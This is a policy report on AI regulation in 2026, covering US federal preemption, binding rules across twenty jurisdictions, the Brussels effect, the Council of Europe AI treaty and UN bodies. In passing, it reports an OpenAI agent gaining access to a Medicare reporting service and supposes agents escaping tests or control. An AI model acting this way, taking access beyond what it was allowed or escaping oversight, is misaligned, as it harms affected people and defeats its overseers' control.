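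The most detailed attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

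For frontier safety alone, the bargain is less one-sided than this reaction implies. Neither California nor New York requires regular outside audits, so a well-run federal audit could reveal more than a published framework. Congress could, however, suspend the state laws and then fund or enforce the audits poorly.

The companies also disagree about replacing state laws with federal ones. According to Gao, OpenAI wants a national standard to replace state laws, and hopes that large states will first pass similar laws that Congress can copy. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. It also supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous releases.

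By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden state AI laws, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to apply within weeks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The case against international regulation

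The administration opposes burdensome AI rules abroad as well as at home. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the UN's dialogue in July 2026, an American official spoke instead about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. In this view, the United States would lose its lead under heavy regulation, and China would benefit. Supporters can also argue that treaties are slow, whereas the Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline within days.

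Critics answer that American policy is already restrictive, only less predictable. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. They wanted Congress to replace changing instructions with transparent rules. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in a July commentary, which Tanner and colleagues cite, that the embargo damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. A hospital in Portugal, for example, may hesitate to depend on a model that an American official can switch off without notice. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join.

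The worry about China is a strong argument against rules that bind only American companies, but a much weaker one against an agreement that also binds Chinese companies. The president has since discussed joint guardrails with China.

### The president's change of tone and the new Congress

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that week, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By the end of the month Trump had signed the voluntary safety accord with AI CEOs and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director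 of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He now accepts that AI needs some management, but he has not asked Congress to impose safety duties on developers.

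The elections of 3 November may matter more, because they gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says this could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Trump can still veto a bill, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so any federal standard will probably need support from both parties. Oversight is easier because a committee majority can summon executives and officials without the president's signature, and it could demand to see the unpublished framework.

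## Whether countries fall behind one another

American officials argue that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI, and ministers elsewhere have similar worries. A country can fall behind in several ways. It may lack rules that others have, or lack the staff and legal powers to enforce the rules it has. Its rules may also drive away AI companies, investment or products. The EU has the most extensive binding rules on frontier models but a small team to enforce them. Britain has no law on frontier models, though its testing institute is one of the most capable in the world.

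### Binding rules in twenty jurisdictions

The broadest evidence on rules comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Josephine Schwab and four colleagues. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. None is home to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a condition that excludes the United States and China. Britain is included although Google DeepMind has its main office in London, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American. The researchers also chose jurisdictions for regional variety and for texts in languages they could handle, so they warn against generalising from the sample.

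They searched official texts for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who has the duty, how firm the wording is and whether the text is binding. They also recorded an absence when a full search of one area found nothing. By 30 July 2026 they had 382 provisions from 101 texts and 205 confirmed absences.

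Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany. The gap is widest in evaluation, where 6 of 136 provisions are binding. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

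A country's global influence is a poor predictor of how strict its AI rules are. Japan ranks third on the study's combined score for economic, diplomatic and technical strength but has no binding provisions. The most demanding texts outside the EU are bills in Brazil (ranked twelfth), Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which had passed.

These counts measure how much governments have written, not how strict the texts are or whether anyone obeys them. The categories also come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models, but a later section lists a South Korean provision that does.

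### The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China

| Country | Main instrument | Binding duties specific to frontier developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law; binding rules on online safety (2023) and crime (2026) cover some uses | None | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and cannot stop a release |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | None | Government can investigate and advise; no fines |
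| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, if two other conditions hold: assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the science minister | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000); first year mainly guidance |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | None by capability; public services that can influence opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing | The internet regulator can order corrections or suspend a service |

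British governments long preferred to let existing regulators deal with particular uses of AI. The government that took office in 2024 promised to also regulate the most powerful models, but had not done so a year later (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Britain still has no such law. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, ministers could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

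In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British rules. The government cannot demand access to a model, require a company to report an incident or halt a release.

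On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that his main reason is that Britain might lose access to frontier models. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Reynolds's position is compatible with the October clause, since a power to inspect some companies is different from a duty on all of them. But a developer that would leave Britain over compulsory testing might also object to compulsory inspection.

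Japan has no binding duties for frontier developers, but its companies may face more pressure than that implies. A Japanese expert consulted for the twenty-jurisdiction study said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline also requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to show that their systems have passed certain checks, and to repeat those checks after a major update. The guideline does not apply to developers that sell only to private customers.

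South Korea is the only country in the sample outside the EU with its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Kim (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains that the safety duty applies only if a system meets three conditions. Its training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use the most advanced technology, and it must threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore not be subject to the Korean duty, but the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk.

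The Korean fines are tiny for any company that can afford to train such a model, and the government has so far preferred guidance to punishment. Six months after the law took effect, companies were still asking which systems count as "high-impact", the law's category for sensitive uses, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). South Korea is well ahead of Britain in making rules, but it is less clear that it is ahead in enforcing them.

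China regulated generative AI before the EU did. Its interim measures require providers to use lawfully obtained training data and to prevent prohibited content, including content that undermines state power. They do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public in mainland China. The Chinese government therefore has strong control over what reaches the public, but the measures were not written to address AI agents that escape human control or companies that secretly use models internally. Whether China is ahead of the EU depends on whether controlling political content counts as AI safety.

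### The Brussels effect

A country without rules of its own may still benefit from somebody else's. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. It can happen because companies apply the EU's rules to all their customers, or because other governments copy them. In her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford sets out five conditions for companies to do so:

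- The EU market is large enough that companies do not want to leave it.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away. European consumers stay where they are, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
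- Companies cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

For frontier AI, the first and fourth conditions largely hold, because the AI Act applies to whoever sells in Europe. Enforcement is doubtful while the AI Office has so few safety staff. The last condition is the most disputed, and an example with invented numbers shows why it matters.

Suppose a developer expects to earn €900 million in the EU before compliance costs. If it complies only in the EU, it pays €300 million for compliance and €400 million to maintain two versions of its model, or €700 million in all. Complying worldwide costs €500 million. The developer therefore complies worldwide, and its customers in Brazil get the European safeguards without a Brazilian law requiring them.

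If the two versions differ only in their paperwork, maintaining both might cost €50 million. Complying only in the EU would then cost €350 million, and the Brazilian customers would get nothing extra.

Now suppose the original costs apply but the developer expects to earn only €450 million in the EU. Even worldwide compliance, the cheaper option, would lose money, so the developer withholds the model from Europe, or it might delay the release instead. If clearer guidance is likely to cut the cost of worldwide compliance to €350 million within a year, and waiting would lose €60 million in earnings, the developer can still make €40 million by waiting. Unclear rules can therefore delay a product's release in Europe even if the final rules are affordable.

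### Evidence for and against the effect

Golpayegani and colleagues compare the AI Act's reach to that of the EU's data protection law, the usual example of the Brussels effect. The twenty-jurisdiction study cites a 2026 objection by the researcher Christoph that companies can more easily limit their compliance with AI rules to one market. To comply with data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers.

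On the other side, the study cites Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market would be costly. This is persuasive for some measures. A company that protects its model weights against theft to comply with European law has protected them for everyone, and a dangerous capability found in a test for the AI Office is just as dangerous in Brazil. The argument is less persuasive for reports to the AI Office or access for European evaluators, which a company can easily confine to Europe.

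Companies' behaviour is consistent with both views. OpenAI wrote one governance framework for both the EU's Code and California's law, which suggests that maintaining separate safety practices is not worthwhile. But OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks before the AI Act became law, so the Act does not fully explain their safety practices. Even a company with many European users may resist, as Meta did when it refused to sign the Code.

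Governments have copied the EU selectively. In the sample, only South Korea and the EU use a compute threshold and a power to designate models, but the Korean threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's repealed order. Elsewhere, governments have borrowed the AI Act's category of high-risk systems but not its category of general-purpose models. Chile's bill follows the AI Act closely, but two Chilean experts consulted by the researchers did not expect it to advance in its present form. Switzerland has hardly any rules on general-purpose models, which an expert reviewer attributed to reliance on the AI Act's reach. This reliance helps the Swiss only if companies treat them like EU customers.

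Lee and Nam (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, report that South Korean industry expected the start of EU enforcement to have a limited additional effect at home because the country already had its own AI law, although exporters would have to prepare.

Australia is the most recent addition. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). These duties resemble the AI Act's, but Australia did not necessarily copy them. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plan as a response to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained access to a reporting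 service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Governments that suffer similar incidents may write similar laws without drawing on the AI Act.

Some researchers think the EU's opportunity to set the world's rules is closing. Christoph argues that European requirements can shape how companies build frontier models only if the EU specifies them early enough, because until then companies create their own arrangements for each country, which become expensive to unify. Anton Leicht argues that rules with foreign reach worked when few people paid attention to them, but AI is now a matter of national strategy and the American government resists foreign limits on its companies.

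The argument about timing is strongest for high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed those rules and published only one harmonised standard. It is weaker for frontier models, whose rules have applied since August 2025. Leicht's argument applies to both, and the AI Office's first cases will test that argument. If the Commission imposes a requirement on OpenAI or Anthropic and the company then adopts it worldwide, that will be much better evidence of a Brussels effect than a similarity between two laws.

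### Regulatory arbitrage and the race to the bottom

Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a company moves its activities to a place with weaker rules. A race to the bottom follows if governments respond by weakening their own rules.

In another example with invented numbers, two countries each have AI companies worth 10 to them. If a country has lax rules, both countries each lose 4 to accidents and misuse, because the harm crosses borders. If only one country is lax, some companies move there from the strict country. The table shows the results when the companies that move are worth 6 and when they are worth only 1.

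| Rules | Companies worth 6 move | Companies worth 1 move |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 10 each | 10 each |
| One lax, one strict | Lax country 12, strict country 0 | Lax country 7, strict country 5 |
| Both lax | 2 each | 2 each |

If the companies that move are worth 6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being lax, and both end up with 2. If the companies that move are worth only 1, each country does better by being strict. In this model, a race starts only if the industry a country gains by loosening its rules is worth more than the harm the looser rules do to it.

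Laws that also apply to foreign companies, like the AI Act, make countries less likely to compete by loosening their rules, because a developer gains little by moving from Paris to Singapore if it still wants French customers. Rules on training or internal use are easier to escape, because a company can do that work in another country.

The model leaves out the danger that worries Reynolds. Britain hosts few of the companies it wants to regulate, so it has more to lose as a customer, and Ritchie and colleagues note that it lacks the EU's power to shape markets. Yet binding rules have not cut the EU off from frontier models, and by September 2026 its cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer might care less about losing British customers than EU ones, but Britain is still a rich market, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, insists that Parliament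 can set the terms for AI sold there.

### Have companies moved or withheld products?

Some companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU, and its April 2025 licence for Llama 4 still barred European companies from using such models directly. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch.

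Meta blamed data protection law, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Neither blamed the AI Act. These cases show that European rules can delay or block a release, so Reynolds's worry is reasonable. They are weaker evidence that safety duties would have the same effect, since those duties may burden a company much less than opening its phones to competitors or giving up training data.

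It is hard to find a well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters, or keeping a model out of Europe, specifically because of the AI Act. However, companies may not disclose such decisions, and a start-up that chose San Francisco over Berlin would not appear in any list of companies that moved. The most dramatic withdrawal of 2026, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, followed an American export control directive.

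The location of the leading companies also gives little support to the idea that rules decide where the industry grows. Japan and Switzerland have no binding rules on general-purpose models and no frontier developer. California has a binding safety law and is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, while China requires security assessments and is home to the strongest developers of open-weight models. The comparison shows that light regulation is not enough to create a frontier industry, which also needs capital, computing power and skilled people. It can't show that regulation is harmless, because these companies were established before most of the rules.

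Companies may also object less to strict rules than to rules that differ between countries. Sim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business argues that inconsistent national rules discourage investment in AI, and that governments should build on international standards. Amazon has an interest in this because it sells in many countries. But this is an argument for coordination, and a government that weakens its rules to undercut its neighbours makes the inconsistency worse.

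### A race, imitation or delay?

In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules soon after a rival does, in order to keep or attract companies. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules partly fits this pattern. It came after the American government turned against regulation, and the EU's official reasons included competitiveness. But much of the delay was due to late standards, and the EU kept its rules for frontier models.

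Other governments moved in the opposite direction. South Korea's law took effect two months after the Commission proposed the postponement. New York had adopted a frontier law in the meantime, and Australia announced its plan after the postponement had become law. *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Australia presents its rules as a way to build trust and attract investment. The British committee similarly argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. Governments often claim that their policies attract investment, so Australia's claim is weak evidence of what investors want, but it does show that some ministers do not see safety rules as a handicap.

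Imitation among countries explains part of the record, especially the spread of common vocabulary and compute thresholds, but ordinary delay explains more of the record on binding duties. Brazil's bill dates from 2023 and Chile's from 2024. Britain still has no frontier AI law more than two years after its government promised one, and Australia has not set a date for its bill.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is just slow to legislate or is holding back to compete with other countries, because a government that fears losing companies can leave a bill in committee without repealing anything. Britain is the clearest recent case of competition holding back a safety law, since Reynolds openly gave such a fear as a reason. But it is only one case, and the fear was more about access to American models than about losing British companies.

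### Legal time and technical time

Every country may be falling behind the technology itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) that models' "time horizons" on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

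The EU postponed its rules for hiring and credit scoring by 16 months. If METR's rate lasts, time horizons will double about 4.4 times in such a period:

16 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.4, and 2^4.4 ≈ 21

Without rounding the number of doublings, the factor is nearly 22. The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so 16 months later the horizon would be almost 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the seven months METR estimated in early 2025, the factor would be about 5.

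When task length grows by a factor of 21, the danger need not grow, or a law's usefulness shrink, by the same factor. A hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants does so whether the model inside it can work alone for an hour or a month, and the same rule on testing for bias can apply in both cases. The postponement also left in force the rules for frontier models, which are the models METR's measure mostly covers.

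The comparison matters more for rules that depend on a fixed number, such as the AI Act's compute threshold, or on an old test. A test designed for tasks that take a few hours may not measure what an agent can do in a week.

Some legal deadlines are much shorter than 16 months. Signatories to the EU's Code must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and METR's rate implies about a threefold increase in that time. They must report the worst incidents within two days. A legislature can therefore write a duty once and require companies to keep the evidence current, if the regulator has enough people to read what the companies send.

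## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international treaty on AI, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but had not entered into force by December 2026. A treaty could give countries without their own AI law a common minimum level of protection, but the wording of this one leaves much of that level to each government.

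### The Council of Europe and who may join

The Council of Europe is an organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its 46 members include all 27 EU countries and others such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It drafts treaties, which governments decide whether to ratify, but unlike the EU it cannot pass laws that bind companies.

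States outside Europe can join many Council of Europe treaties, and the Council's convention on cybercrime has more than seventy parties. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the AI treaty, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, and they may sign it at any time. Any other non-member can join only after the treaty is in force, and every existing party must consent to its invitation. China and India would need an invitation because neither took part in the negotiations.

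*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that five Latin American states took part in drafting the treaty, but that no country from the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, excluding their richest states) had signed it by July 2025. Uruguay signed in September 2025.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out seven principles for the whole life of an AI system: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures for most of them.

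In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that the word "maintain" lets a party rely on laws it already has, and that the party's measures may include "administrative and non-legally binding measures". The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. A government that considers its privacy and discrimination laws adequate could therefore ratify the treaty and pass very little new legislation. However, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a court could read the treaty more strictly.

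| Subject | Decisive wording | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and impacts (Article 16) | "adopt or maintain measures" | Have a process to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; the treaty sets no limit on acceptable risk |
| Testing before first use (Article 16) | "where appropriate" | Decide when to require it |
| Bans (Article 16) | "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" | Consider banning uses it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
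| Remedies (Article 14) | "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" | Give people enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 15) | "shall seek to ensure" | Make an effort, depending on the context |
| National oversight (Article 26) | "independently and impartially" | Set up or name at least one body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance |

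Suppose Norway ratifies the treaty and a Norwegian welfare office uses software to flag benefit claims as possible fraud. If the software can significantly affect people's rights, Norway must ensure that the office documents how the software works and how the office uses it. A claimant who loses benefits must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and must also be able to complain to an authority. An independent body must oversee compliance, though Norway could give that job to an existing regulator.

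The treaty has no court of its own, so governments that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, follows up on implementation. It can make recommendations but cannot impose fines or carry out inspections. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference will write its own rules of procedure by consensus in the year after the treaty enters into force. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews with people involved in the process, predicts that the first states to ratify will strongly influence how much the reports disclose. Strict reporting would make the treaty more effective, but it might also deter other governments from joining.

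Judged on the three dimensions that Shaffer and Pollack use, the treaty creates obligations, but most are imprecise and no outside body can enforce them.

### The dispute over companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice at any time.

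This compromise followed a long argument between the United States and the EU. According to Hoxtell, the American negotiators would accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, because Congress had not agreed on rules for companies and the Biden administration could act only under existing law. They wanted an opt-in model, in which the treaty would cover private companies only if their government chose to include them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the Americans.

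The European Commission negotiated for the EU. It wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, as the AI Act does, with the possibility of opting out. It had slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because it did not want the treaty to conflict with the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. In January 2024 it was preparing to oppose the US-led push to exempt companies, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. But the Europeans also wanted the United States, home to the leading AI companies, to sign, according to the National Law Review, so the Commission offered an opt-out from some of the obligations. The negotiators agreed on the final text in March 2024.

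Hoxtell is mostly right that the opt-in model prevailed, but a party must still address the risks its companies create and explain how it will do so. The weakness is in what counts as an appropriate measure. The explanatory report lists "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation" as a possible measure, so a government could argue that voluntary pledges like those from Seoul are enough.

The two sides swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to make it harder for governments that violate human rights to join, and partly because it thought democracies should not use security as an excuse. The Commission had no mandate to agree, since EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act. The final text does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding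 that those activities respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty. The treaty therefore applies when a police force uses facial recognition to find shoplifters, but a government need not apply it when its intelligence service uses the same software to watch suspected spies.

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Before the final round, a coalition of civil society groups had opposed both exemptions in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. Civil society and industry had 68 representatives at the talks, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. Companies had less reason to complain because, according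 to Hoxtell, American firms expected no new rules from the treaty and European firms would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell also reports that far fewer industry representatives attended after a working draft came out in July 2023.

### Signatures and ratifications

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). It was still the only party on 23 October, according to a Dutch government treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The database lists 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

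The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. In October the treaty therefore still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. France, Germany and the other EU countries have not signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

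The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified it the day after the database's October list, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

This pace is not unusual. The Council's first data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. Hoxtell thought in November 2025 that the AI treaty would probably get enough ratifications, but that the United States, which had signed it, was highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. The EU had made the treaty less strict largely to get American support.

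### What a party has to change

When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act, and possibly through other EU laws. A company that sells AI in Europe therefore doesn't have to follow a separate set of rules for the treaty.

Because the AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, the EU would have treaty duties concerning hiring software ten months before the Act's rules on it applied if the treaty entered into force in February 2027. During those ten months, the EU would have to rely on its data protection and anti-discrimination laws. The treaty allows this, so it adds little for a party that already has such laws.

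A party without an AI law has more to do. It must check whether its existing laws cover the treaty's principles and remedies, fill any gaps, name an independent oversight body and declare how it will deal with companies. Norway has said it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A country that makes Ukraine's choice might combine consumer law with official guidance and never pass an AI law.

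The Council of Europe also offers practical help through HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It developed the method with the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, and governments can use it without signing the treaty. A training course in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. For a small country with no AI regulator, this help may be more useful than the treaty's general principles. But Hoxtell warns that small states may lack the money for effective oversight bodies, and the Council's own budget has been tight since it expelled Russia in 2022.

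### Can a loose treaty become a strict one?

During the negotiations, critics complained that the text was becoming closer to a declaration than a binding agreement, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. This is a fair description of the final treaty as it applies to companies, but too harsh for public authorities, because the treaty requires independent oversight, a way to complain and regular reports, none of which the summit declarations require. States also cannot exclude individual articles when they ratify the treaty, although federal states may limit their obligations in areas that their constituent states control.

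Defenders can reply that framework treaties work this way. States first agree on principles and a place to meet, then add precise duties through protocols, which are separate treaties that need their own ratifications. The AI treaty's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and the Conference of the Parties can discuss them.

This method's best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to cooperate and do research, but did not require them to reduce any chemical. Thirty months later, states signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals doing most of the damage, by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. The protocol was ready before the Vienna Convention entered into force, so the AI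 treaty's slow start does not rule out something similar.

However, several things that helped in the ozone case are missing for AI. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica within weeks of the Vienna Convention, only a few companies made the chemicals, and the United States, one of the largest producers, pushed for cuts. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten existing cuts for all parties. Every party must accept an amendment to the AI treaty.

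Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, and the hacking incidents of 2026 may alarm governments as the ozone hole did. But the American government opposes robust regulation, and China is outside the treaty. The Council of Europe adopted the AI treaty in May 2024, and thirty months later it had one known ratification. The ozone precedent shows that a loose treaty can become strict if the main producing countries want it to, but there is little sign yet that they want this for the AI treaty.

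### What it offers on frontier models

The treaty does not mention frontier models, set a compute threshold or require tests for dangerous capabilities, which is one reason some people want a new treaty on frontier AI. The drafters did take some inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The treaty's duty to reduce risks could extend to a model that helped someone make a pathogen, because such a model would threaten people's right to life. However, each party would decide how to respond.

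The treaty's research exemption is more relevant to frontier models than it first appears. It covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, "unless testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption protects a company whose agent escapes from a test. The treaty's exemption depends on what the test could do to people, so it would probably not apply if an agent under test could break into a hospital and copy patients' records. Even then, the government responsible would have wide discretion over what to require of the company.

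Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts" and in the private sector. This duty applies even to research that is otherwise exempt. The Commission and the American authorities are both investigating OpenAI and Anthropic but have announced no exchange of evidence. If the EU and the United States were both parties, Article 25 would give them a reason to compare what the companies had told them, although either side could refuse under the words "as appropriate". The United States would first have to ratify the treaty.

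## The United Nations process and the groupings led by China and the United States

China did not help negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty, and the United States is unlikely to ratify it. Both belong to the United Nations, the only AI forum that includes every government. Each has also gathered its own partners, China around a new organisation in Shanghai and the United States around the supply of chips and minerals. In September 2026 the two agreed to hold a separate bilateral dialogue.

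### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China led the second, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and oversee AI. That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set out the details eleven months later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

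The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Their main task is to write an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The report summarises existing studies of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and the members do no research of their own.

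The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. It makes no decisions, and its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. In 2027 the co-chairs must also consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas". These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

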